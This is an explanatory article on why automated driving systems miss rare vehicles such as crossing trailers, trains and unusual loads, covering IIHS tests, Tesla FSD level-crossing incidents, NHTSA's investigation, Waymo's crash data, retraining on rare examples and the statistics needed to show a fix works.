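The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, uses a semitrailer as a test target, but not one crossing the test car's path. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the test car approaches a stopped car, motorcycle or trailer from behind. IIHS tests both warnings and automatic braking with the car and motorcycle, but only warnings with the trailer.

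IIHS replaced its tests at 12 and 25 mph with tests at 31, 37 and 43 mph after every car began earning the top rating. It added a trailer and a motorcycle because its research had found automatic emergency braking (AEB) less effective with them. In that research, five cars with top ratings in the old test sounded a warning in about nine out of ten approaches to a standard car target. The rate fell below eight in ten for a school bus, a fire truck and two kinds of trailer, and to about seven in ten for motorcycles, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

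Motorcycles are understandably hard to detect because they are narrow, but trouble with large vehicles is harder to explain. David Kidd, who led the study, said in IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* that large vehicles should be easier to detect but that their dimensions seem to confuse the algorithms. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that camera detectors do much worse on large objects than on cars. The drop in performance appeared even with vehicles approached from behind, usually the most common view in training data.

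Police-reported crashes show the same gap. AEB reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, but only by 38% with medium and heavy trucks and 41% with motorcycles, according to The Car Guide's *Auto Braking Systems Less Effective With Motorcycles, Large Trucks, IIHS Finds*. The figures cover 2017 to 2021, so they describe older systems.

Newer cars did better in a later round of the tougher test, with 22 of 30 vehicles earning one of the top two ratings, good or acceptable, according to Autobody News' *Automakers Improve Automatic Emergency Braking, But Gaps Remain*. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that the poor-rated vehicles all hit a motorcycle target in the centre of the lane at 31 mph. In most runs, though, they warned of the semitrailer in time. That is encouraging for cars approaching a stopped truck from behind, but it doesn't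 show that they would brake for the truck or recognise it from the side.

The US rule on AEB, as NHTSA issued it in April 2024, does not cover trucks or other vehicles driving across a car's path. The rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, set a deadline of September 2029 for nearly all new light vehicles to have AEB that meets its standard. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it at up to 62 mph, in tests where the lead vehicle is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. The rule also requires braking for pedestrians, including those crossing the road.

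### Trains and Full Self-Driving

A train is an extreme case of an unusually shaped crossing vehicle. It can be more than a kilometre long, and it cannot swerve or stop quickly enough to avoid a car. But trains cross roads only at fixed places, which are usually marked with signs and often have lights and barriers. US rules require active crossing signals to give at least 20 seconds' warning, so a car there has far more time to react than Jeremy Banner's car had at Delray Beach.

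Tesla's FSD has failed to stop at several level crossings. Senator Ed Markey's office (2025) cites a crash in Ohio in which an owner said his car, driving on FSD, went through a crossing arm and skidded off the road near a train, although the lights had been flashing for several seconds. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin tried to cross as a locomotive approached, and the safety observer on board had to stop it.

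On 8 March 2026, a Model 3 near West Covina, California, drove through barriers that had just come down. Dashcam footage shows the car travelling at 23 mph with no sign of slowing until about the moment of impact, when the driver seems to have braked. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* (2026) notes that the barriers were at about the height of the front cameras. A car can stop from that speed in about 12 metres, so lack of time is an unlikely explanation. The evidence suggests a detection failure, although the video would look the same if the car had detected the barrier and ignored it.

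A case in Texas the next month looks quite different. The owner said his car stopped correctly at a lowered arm, with the lights flashing and a train in the distance, then suddenly accelerated. He took about a second to react, then floored the accelerator to clear the tracks. The train passed less than two seconds later, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashed through railroad gate seconds before train* (2026). The only message he described was a prompt asking why the system had disengaged, which appeared after the car had stopped on the other side.

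If his account is right, the car detected a reason to stop but then drove on. That makes a response failure more likely, like that of Waymo's cars when they set off again beside a stopped school bus. The software could also have lost track of the arm or misread the lights while the car waited. Because the driver pressed the accelerator, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself before the rails.

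Other reports describe mistakes in planning. *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn* (Baio, 2025) describes a Tesla that followed another car over a crossing on a green light and stopped on the tracks as the gates came down behind it. In eastern Pennsylvania, FSD steered a Model 3 onto the tracks, and a train hit the car after the people inside had got out. More pictures of trains would not help much with either mistake, because the first car needed to wait until there was room on the far side and the second needed to distinguish a railway from a road.

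These cases come mainly from owners and their dashcams. NBC News found more than 40 reports on social media and interviewed six drivers, four of whom had video, according to Electrek. The reports prove that the failures happen, but not how often. Baio notes that more people online seem to have praised FSD than complained about it, and some say that it handles crossings correctly. But satisfied owners have little reason to film an uneventful stop, so the number of posts isn't a useful measure of how often FSD succeeds or fails.

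### What the car's display shows

Tesla's central screen draws the traffic around the car, and drivers waiting at level crossings have filmed it showing trains as road vehicles. In one video described by Futurism, the train appeared as semi-trailers and then as a line of stretched cars. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Duped Into Thinking Trains Are Actually Big Cars* found similar videos going back to 2023, some showing the train as a row of pickups. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display*, Elon Musk promised to fix the display after an owner posted an example of a freight train drawn as trucks.

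These cars had detected something large in the right place and given it the closest available label. The wrong label could still cause prediction errors. At 40 mph, a 22-metre truck clears a given point in just over a second, whereas a 1,800-metre train takes about 100 seconds. Software that treated the train as separate trucks might predict that a gap would open.

A car has to stop for the lights and barriers at a crossing before any train is in view, so labelling trains correctly would not be enough. Aregay reports that one Cybertruck owner suspected FSD did not recognise crossing gates because the screen never showed them. He then had to brake hard to avoid driving into a train. His suspicion may be right, but the display is weak evidence for it. A driving network can respond to things that the display software has no picture for, and the planning software can mishandle an object that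 the display does show.

### NHTSA's investigation and Tesla's updates

On 29 September 2025, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to investigate FSD at level crossings. Eight days later the agency opened PE25-012, a wider investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA (2025) listed 58 incidents, which involved 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths, and estimated that 2.88 million cars had the system.

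Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. The opening document mentions level crossings only as another place where such violations might occur. In a December letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2025) included violations of signals, signs and markings at railway crossings in its definition of the alleged defect. The agency had gathered 80 reports by then, though some may describe the same incident.

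NHTSA asked Tesla for the details needed to separate detection failures from response failures. It requested a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation, that covered what the software detected, its planned response, the information it gave the driver and the driver's actions. The agency also asked for the miles driven on FSD each month, every relevant software change and any evidence that each change had reduced the problem. Tesla's full answers, which could show whether its updates worked, are not public.

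Tesla's answers to NHTSA were originally due on 19 January 2026. Electrek reported that Tesla told the agency it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day. At that rate, the review would take about four weeks. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) shows that the agency granted another partial extension on 20 March.

According to the opening document, several cars had run a red light at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action to fix the problem there, but does not say what Tesla changed. A change to map data or to how the cars handle that set of signals could stop the violations in Joppa without improving the cars' performance elsewhere.

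The closest thing to an announced fix for level crossings was FSD version 14.3, which Tesla began releasing the day after the Texas incident. In the release notes, Tesla promised better handling of "rare and unusual objects extending, hanging, or leaning into the vehicle path." A lowered barrier fits that description, but Tesla did not mention barriers or trains. The Texas incident is unlikely to have prompted the change, since a company needs longer than a day to train and test a release.

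In August 2026, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 14.3.7, the newest at the time, approached a level crossing at 9 mph with the lights flashing and a train sounding its horn. The car slowed but kept going until the driver braked, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*. The driver, car journalist Lei Xing, confirmed the software version. A car can stop in about three metres at 9 mph, so the software might still have braked in time, but a driver can't reasonably wait to find out.

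This case is better evidence about repeats than the earlier ones because the software version is known. If the car would not have stopped, the case shows that version 14.3 and its successors did not eliminate failures at active crossings. It does not show whether those failures became rarer. It also does not show that retraining failed, because Tesla has not said whether it trained the new version on level crossings.

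Tesla began sending version 15 of Full Self-Driving to early testers in November 2026. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe a vision network trained on millions of internet videos to make it generalise better, a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, and better detection of road signs, small animals, debris and chains. Training on more varied video is a sensible response to rare objects, because the company doesn't have to anticipate each one. But the rate of critical interventions at level crossings could still be unchanged if they are a small share of the total.

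### Waymo's crash rate at intersections

The best evidence that automated cars can handle ordinary crossing traffic comes from a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo researchers. It compared human drivers with Waymo cars that had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel through January 2025.

The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and sorted them into 11 types. They compared Waymo's crash rate per mile for each type with a benchmark for human drivers, calculated from crash records for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same areas. Both rates include crashes that the other driver caused.

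Crashes with other vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. Waymo's rate was 96% lower for crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). Airbag deployment is a useful check because it depends less on whether anyone reported a minor injury.

The intervals are far enough from zero that chance cannot explain the difference, but it is based on few crashes. An interval from 87% to 99% is roughly what two or three injury crashes would produce where the benchmark predicted 50 to 75. That is enough crashes to show that the cars are good at intersections in general, but far too few to show how they do with any particular kind of vehicle.

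Waymo has a stake in the result. Outsiders can check its list of crashes against NHTSA's public files, but the mileage comes from the company, and its researchers chose how to build the benchmark. Still, if the true human crash rate were only half of what they calculated, a 96% reduction would become 92%.

A more serious limit is that nearly all of the miles were on city streets, where crossing cars are common and speeds are moderate. Waymo's result is therefore strong evidence that software can detect and predict crossing cars in a city, but only indirect evidence about how it would handle a trailer across a fast, unlit highway like the one at Delray Beach.

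### Why repeated failures can coexist with a low crash rate

A system can have a much lower crash rate than human drivers and still hit one rare type of vehicle every time they meet. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles at intersections, and a robotaxi has 0.04 involving ordinary vehicles. Suppose the robotaxi also meets the rare type once every 10 million miles, and always hits it and injures someone. Those crashes add 0.1 per million miles, for a total of 0.14, which is still 86% below the human rate.

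Over 100 million miles, this hypothetical fleet would have 14 injury crashes, compared with 100 for human drivers. Ten of the 14 would be the same type of crash. A regulator would be right to call that a defect, even though the company's cars were much safer than human drivers. The crash involving the towed pickup in Phoenix was about as rare as this repeated crash, though nobody was hurt.

In this example, fixing the rare failure completely would save ten people from injury, but in a test of 10 million miles it would be expected to prevent only one crash, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck. Overall crash rates are therefore a poor way to test whether retraining on a rare vehicle has worked.

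A Level 2 system's crash rate measures the software and an attentive driver together, so it can miss failures that the driver corrects. Lei braked in time to avoid a crash, so his trip counted as safe miles. Tesla advertises that cars on FSD go 5 to 7 million miles between crashes, compared with about 660,000 for the average US driver. Electrek points out that Tesla does not break the figure down by type of incident, explain how it counts cases where the driver takes over seconds before a crash, or share the data with outside researchers.

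### Cameras alone or with lidar and radar

Tesla's newer cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo's also have lidar and radar. Lidar may explain the difference between Waymo's record at intersections and Tesla's at level crossings. It measures distance directly, and the detectors that used it did much better at long range in tests by Ghilotti and colleagues.

NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which covers 3.2 million Teslas, includes nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The conditions included sun glare, fog and dust. Glare that blinds a camera has little effect on radar, so a second type of sensor would probably have helped in some of these incidents. Tesla told regulators that its software updates would have prevented three of the nine, Newsday reports.

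Tesla's and Waymo's crash rates can't isolate the effect of their sensors. Tesla's FSD has a driver who can correct its mistakes but may have stopped paying attention. It also drives almost anywhere in the US, including rural highways and railway crossings that Waymo's service areas may rarely include. Waymo uses detailed maps, remote staff and more expensive computers, and can suspend service where its cars perform badly. The two companies also count crashes differently. Any of these differences could affect the reported crash rates as much as lidar.

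Tesla's robotaxis would make a fairer comparison with Waymo's, since both carry passengers in cities. NHTSA (2026) put the number of Tesla robotaxis at about 1,000 in October. If each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 36 million miles in a year, enough to detect a large difference in ordinary intersection crashes. The cars would need to drive without safety observers and on roads similar to Waymo's, and their mileage and crash figures would need to be public. That mileage would still be too low to compare how the two fleets handle trains or overturned trucks.

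A cleaner experiment would record the same drives with every sensor, train one detector on the camera data alone and another on all the data, and compare how many trailers, barriers and trains each one missed. This would test detection but not the rules that govern how a car responds, and several recorded failures had little to do with sensors. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar, yet they drove away from school buses they had already stopped for. At West Covina, lidar might well have registered the barrier in time. But the car in Texas had already stopped for a barrier, so another measurement of the barrier's position might not have kept the car there.

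## Experiments in retraining on rare vehicles

Carmakers have said little about whether they retrained their software after the crashes described so far, and even less about how well retraining worked. Published experiments are more informative because they measured detection before and after retraining. In a July 2026 experiment, a detector found 1.0% of tree-hauling trucks before retraining on synthetic video and 69.7% after. Other experiments suggest that such gains carry over poorly to other rare objects, and that retraining can reduce accuracy on common ones. Showing that a failure has almost stopped also takes far more evidence than showing that it has become rarer.

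### The fleet-data loop

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of object and situation that are each rare in driving data. A company with a large fleet can pick one kind, search its cars' recordings for more examples, and retrain its software on those examples. At an event in 2022, Tesla described this process for one failure and gave some numbers.

The failure involved an empty car parked awkwardly near a turn. Autopilot detected the car but predicted that it had stopped for traffic, so the Tesla would have slowed down for it.

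The process starts when the company notices such a mistake. According to Touretzky's *notes from Tesla's AI Day* (2022), Tesla's software keeps running while a person drives, and records moments when the driver does something the software would not have done. In this case, the driver saw that the car was empty and drove past it. In 2016, Tesla had planned a similar comparison with drivers for its radar.

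Engineers then either search the recordings they already have or write a trigger, a rule for which recordings the cars save and upload. For the parked car, a trigger could select recordings in which the software predicted that a car near a turn was waiting and the driver passed it without slowing. A trigger for a missed truck is harder to write because the truck never appears in the software's list of objects. Engineers have to look for indirect signs, such as hard braking by the driver, or run a larger detector over the recordings afterwards.

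Tesla collected 13,900 clips of similar situations and corrected their labels. It also had an evaluation set of 126 clips showing this kind of parked car. Engineers have to keep such a set out of the training data, or the test will partly measure what the network has memorised.

Tesla then retrained the existing network without changing its design. Tesla's presenter showed the original clip again, with the car now correctly marked as parked, and said the new data had been enough to solve the problem. She did not give the error rate on the 126 clips before or after retraining.

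If the new version passes its tests, the company releases it and monitors the fleet for the same mistake. Tesla repeated this process many times, updating its network for vehicle movement five times in 2022.

Badly parked cars were an easier problem than overturned trucks. They are common enough for a fleet to record thousands of them. The mistake caused unnecessary slowing, which a driver can safely override, whereas a car that misses an overturned truck may crash the first time it encounters one.

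### What Tesla and Waymo say they do now

Both companies still describe versions of this loop. In the April 2026 release notes for Full Self-Driving 14.3, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla promised a better response to emergency vehicles, school buses and "other rare vehicles". It attributed better handling of unusual objects in the car's path to "sourcing infrequent events from the fleet". For small animals and complex traffic lights, it trained the software on especially hard examples using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. None of these entries includes a measured improvement.

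Tesla says version 15 of FSD reduced "critical interventions" 25-fold, but it has not defined the term or said what it compared the new version with, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, wrote that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet, and that the difference shows up only over millions of miles.

Even if that is right, a 25-fold reduction leaves 4% of the old interventions. A type of failure that caused 1% of the old interventions could be unchanged, and it would now cause a quarter of those that remain. The new software may also not reach every car, because Teslas with older computers run a reduced version of 14.3 and the company has not said whether they will get version 15.

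Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes software called the Critic, which looks for poor driving in the millions of miles the company's cars cover each week. Riders and communities also report problems. Other software labels the relevant recordings, and Waymo then retrains its models and tests them in simulation before a safety review. For safety-relevant updates, that review uses twelve acceptance criteria, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

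Besides correcting labels, Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each event that the Critic flags and trains the driving software on it, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). This matters for response failures, because a car that drives away from a stopped school bus may have labelled the bus correctly. The training example then has to show the car staying where it is.

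The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same large model, which is one weakness of this setup. If that model represents a strangely towed pickup badly, the simulator may never generate one and the Critic may not detect the driving software's mistake. Waymo reduces this risk with expert review and a separate layer of software that checks each planned path. But neither of the posts about its AI gives a failure rate for any particular kind of vehicle before and after retraining.

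### Finding rare vehicles without naming them

A search for badly parked cars works because someone has already noticed the problem. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Waymo researchers Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) tested a way to find unusual vehicles before anyone had identified the type. They used the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of 1,150 20-second driving scenes. They trained a detector on a tenth of the training scenes and treated the rest as unlabelled.

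The detector summarises each object as a list of numbers called features. Jiang and colleagues trained a second model to estimate p(x), the density of objects with features close to x, and scored each object's rareness as −log p(x). Fewer objects have features close to a flatbed trailer's than to an ordinary car's, so the trailer has a lower p(x) and a higher score.

People then labelled the 1,268 highest-scoring objects, about 3% of those in the unlabelled scenes, following each one through its whole recording. Software labelled the rest. Large vehicles, those over 7 metres in their longest dimension, made up 30.6% of the objects chosen by rareness, compared with 2.6% of objects chosen at random.

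Retraining on these labels raised average precision on large vehicles to about 57%, a relative improvement of 31% over the 43.6% achieved when software labeled all the new scenes. A detector trained on a complete set of human labels scored 60.2%, and the researchers matched that score when they doubled the budget to 6%.

Jiang and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of choosing objects that the detector got wrong, using the correct labels to identify every mistake, but it did not help. Many of the selected objects were inherently hard to detect, such as those that were far away or mostly hidden, and training on more of them does not make similar objects easier to detect. A fleet trigger that simply collects errors could waste much of its labelling budget on such objects.

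In another version of their method, the researchers looked for objects on which five detectors disagreed, then discarded those more than 50 metres away or with few lidar points. This worked well on their dataset, but a car travelling at 71 mph needs about 80 metres to stop, so it must detect objects beyond that cutoff. The cutoff may be less of a problem than it seems, because people labelled each chosen object throughout its recording, including when it was farther away.

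The study used large vehicles as a stand-in for rare ones, but many large vehicles are ordinary buses or trucks. The rarest objects included loading ramps, flatbed trailers and a motorcycle under a trailer, but also some boxes that people had drawn in the wrong place, so someone still has to check what such a search finds.

### The tree-hauling truck

A search cannot find examples that the fleet never recorded. Cheng and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data, but fewer than five clips showed a truck hauling large trees. From behind, branches hid almost the whole truck, so it looked very different from ordinary vehicles. The researchers generated more examples with M4World, a model that produces matching camera video and lidar scans of a driving scene.

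M4World was trained on about 40,000 ten-second clips of ordinary driving. To place an object in a scene, the user specifies a 3D box, a class, a reference picture and a written description. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a video that fits those instructions.

After training on ordinary clips, the model still could not draw rare objects reliably, so the researchers adapted it to the tree-hauling truck. Half of the new training clips showed the truck, and the other half showed ordinary traffic to keep the model from drifting away from normal scenes. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small add-on for a few hundred steps.

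They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks. Because the researchers choose where the truck goes, they already have its position label and don't need to draw it by hand. They trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the synthetic ones.

| Training data | Recall on tree-hauling trucks | Average precision on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|
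| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds. The test contained 99 labelled boxes, so the first detector found one and the second found 69. That difference is too large to be due to chance, and the score on ordinary vehicles barely changed. This is the best evidence so far that a company can make a detection failure much less frequent with only a handful of real recordings.

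The 99 boxes in the test probably show only a few trucks, because each box marks a truck in one frame and few real clips were available. At ten frames per second, a single truck in view for ten seconds could supply all of them. The paper does not say whether the test clips were separate from those used to adapt the generator. If they overlapped, the second detector may have learned to recognise those particular trucks.

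Whether recall of 69.7% is good or bad for a car depends on how the misses are spread. If the detector had an independent 30% chance of missing a truck in each frame, it would miss the truck ten frames in a row about six times in a million, and the car would have plenty of chances to brake. But if it found the same seven trucks out of ten in every frame and never found the other three, the car would hit those three. Misses usually fall between these two cases, since the same truck looks similar from one frame to the next.

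Cheng and colleagues did not compare their method with repeating the few real clips during training, which would take much less work. They also did not report false detections for the truck. A detector trained to recognise a truck covered in branches might mistake a roadside hedge for one, and such mistakes would not lower its recall.

The experiment covers only one odd load. The researchers adapt the generator separately for each rare case, so a truck carrying a boat or a wind-turbine blade would need its own clips and add-on. They also demonstrated a method that needs no rare clips. A user replaces a bus with a cement mixer in the first frame, and the model generates the rest of the video. They showed pictures of the results but did not test whether training on these videos improves detection.

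Cheng and colleagues also did not test the detector in a driving system. They propose, as future work, tests in which driving software interacts with the generated world.

### Whether a gain carries over to other vehicles

A company could reduce repeats much faster if retraining on one rare vehicle also improved detection of others. There is little direct evidence on this, but the closest results are not encouraging. When Jiang and colleagues used the true sizes to select only large vehicles for labelling, detection improved for large vehicles but not for regular ones. In an older experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, retraining on odd poses of 30 objects barely helped with new objects.

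Both experiments used little data by current standards, and some newer networks handle unusual poses almost as well as people do. Broad training, such as Tesla's use of internet videos for version 15, may help more with vehicles nobody has thought of, while targeted collection works better for failures the company already knows about. A company can use both, as Tesla appears to do.

### Whether retraining makes other things worse

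A neural network uses the same weights for common and rare objects, so retraining it on a rare truck can also change how it handles ordinary cars. When Feldman and colleagues retrained three detectors on pictures of emergency lights, they saw this kind of side effect in one, which became considerably worse.

Studies of motion prediction report the same problem. A common remedy is to show the model rare cases more often or give them more weight in training. *Addressing Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that such methods often improve predictions in rare cases but make them less accurate in frequent ones. The paper's own model sends different kinds of scene to different specialised subnetworks, so that learning a rare case interferes less with the rest.

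Newer methods may improve predictions in rare cases with little loss of overall accuracy. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) scores each recorded path by how hard it is to predict, how close it comes to a collision and how complex the movement is, then uses those scores to guide training. On the hardest 1% of cases, the model's prediction error was up to 28.8% lower than that of the best earlier models, and its overall accuracy remained competitive. But 28.8% was the largest reduction among several comparisons, and a lower average error does not guarantee a correct prediction for any particular unusual vehicle.

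Adding many examples of a rare object also raises the probability a detector assigns to it. Suppose a blurred green shape at the roadside is 100,000 times more likely to be a tree than a tree-hauling truck. If the truck appears 1,000 times too often in the training data, the detector will tend to learn odds of 100 to 1 and misclassify more trees as trucks.

The distortion was much greater in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Their original data contained fewer than five clips of the truck in at least 200,000 hours, or 72 million clips of the same length. Synthetic clips made up 1% of the second training set, so the truck appeared more than 100,000 times as often. The score on ordinary scenes stayed steady, which suggests that this did little harm, but that test would not reveal a false detection that happens once in a million scenes. Across a large fleet, such errors could still cause a lot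 of false braking.

It is even harder to check whether retraining on one rare object has damaged detection of another, because the test needs examples of both. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), a study of forgetting in retrained driving models, combined 14 driving datasets and searched them for rare items such as police officers, ships and geese. Even this collection had too few rare scenes, so the researchers added more data. A carmaker can partly solve the problem by keeping the evaluation sets from all past failures and running them before each release. This would catch the return of a known failure, but not damage to the detection of objects nobody has tested.

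### How many clean encounters prove a fix

After a company retrains its software on a rare vehicle, the software may still fail in a fraction p of encounters with that vehicle. If the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the usual 95% confidence level, we can rule out any failure rate p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest p we cannot rule out therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

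The table shows what this means for stopped school buses and the pickup towed backwards. The bus figures are based on an assumed 3,000 encounters a week, since Waymo says its cars meet thousands. The pickup figures are based on the one known encounter in about 10 million miles.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time for stopped school buses | Miles for the towed pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
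| 1 in 10 | 30 | Less than a day | 300 million |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week | 30 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 weeks | 300 billion |

Real driving can provide the proof for school buses in a few months, but it never will for the pickup. Waymo's cars had driven a little over 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, too few to rule out even a failure rate of one in ten. At 5 million miles a week, driving 300 billion miles would take more than 1,100 years.

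With one failure in n encounters, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 encounters instead of 30,000. Even that rate may be too high for a common hazard, because at 3,000 school bus encounters a week it would still allow a violation about every three weeks.

Showing that a fix has had some effect takes much less testing. If the old software failed every time, five encounters without a failure would be enough to show that the new version fails less than half the time. A version that failed half the time would have only a 3% chance of passing all five. In many disputes about whether an update "worked", people mix up these two standards.

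The 3/n rule also assumes that the company counts every encounter, that the encounters are independent and that the software stays the same. Cars that pass the same bus at the same stop every morning do not provide a new test each time. Strictly speaking, each new software release resets the count to zero, unless the company can show that its changes do not affect the case being tested.

Drivers using a Level 2 system can cut an encounter short, and they choose when to use the system. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a page of safety data on Full Self-Driving, that lighting and road difficulty may affect that choice. Encounters without problems could therefore be mostly easy ones.

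Engineers can learn more from each encounter by recording the distance at which the software detects the vehicle instead of a pass or fail. Suppose software detects 100 overturned trucks at an average of 150 metres, with a standard deviation of 15 metres, and the car needs 80 metres to stop. If the distances followed a bell curve, the software would detect a truck too late fewer than two times in a million. But the distances do not follow a bell curve when a detector usually works well and occasionally misses a truck altogether, so this estimate could leave out the complete misses, which matter most.

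### What replay and simulation can add

A company can make up for some of the missing encounters by running its new detector on every old recording it has of a crossing trailer and counting the trailers it misses. This is a good test of detection because the camera images are real and do not depend on what the new software does with them. The test assumes that future cars will have similar cameras, that the recordings include trailers the old software missed, and that engineers did not use the same recordings for training.

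Replay is a poor test of driving. If the new software braked earlier than the old software, the car would be in a different place a second later, and the recorded images would no longer match its position. Other drivers would also react differently. Waymo therefore considers replay alone insufficient and uses closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic responds to the car.

Simulation can also include a rare vehicle in every run, so 30,000 encounters with a towed pickup take computing time instead of 300 billion miles of driving. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that can start from a real event and continue it with generated camera images and lidar scans. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, engineers can change the road layout and other drivers' behaviour, describe a new scene in words, or turn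 an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation. The Decoder notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

Applied to simulated encounters, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. To draw a conclusion about real roads, the company has to assume that software that passes in simulation would also pass in reality.

One way to check whether a simulator is realistic is to run the same situation in simulation and in the real world, then compare how the vehicle drives. Waabi, a self-driving company, reports that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in such paired tests, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, argues that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on them.

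That demand is sensible, but meeting it would also take a very large number of tests. If 0.3% of simulated passes would have been failures on a real road, that would be 30 in every 10,000, or 30 times the failure rate the company wants to rule out. Waabi's score does not measure this directly, because two drives can differ slightly and both be safe. To show that fewer than one simulated pass in 10,000 would be a failure on a real road, a company would need about 30,000 paired tests without a mismatch. It could run them with common vehicles, which are far easier to find than rare ones, but it would then have to assume that the simulator draws a towed pickup as realistically as a sedan.

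Simulated encounters also have to vary the vehicle itself and include each case in realistic proportions. If engineers build one digital pickup and change its speed, the weather and the light 30,000 times, they have still tested only one pickup. A simulator in which most towed vehicles hang straight will understate the failure rate if the software fails mainly on those that hang at an angle. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes drawing simulated behaviour from real-world statistics to avoid this kind of mismatch, but a fleet that has met something only once has hardly any statistics to draw from.

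Dashcam videos from other drivers could provide more of them. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,375 videos of roadworks in US cities into 4,244 simulated scenes, then checked each scene by replaying and scoring the human driver's path. The drivers had completed their trips without incident, so a low score usually pointed to an error in the reconstruction or the map. Only 2,201 scenes passed. Because the simulator's scoring is strict, the check may also have rejected some accurate scenes, possibly the more unusual ones.

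The researchers then tested five versions of driving software on the scenes that had passed. The best one, which combined a neural network with a rule-based safety check, scored about 60 out of 100 when the other traffic could react to it. The purely learned versions scored between 18 and 40. All five versions received the exact position of every object, so better detection would not have improved the scores, and these simulations cannot test whether a camera would have detected the objects.
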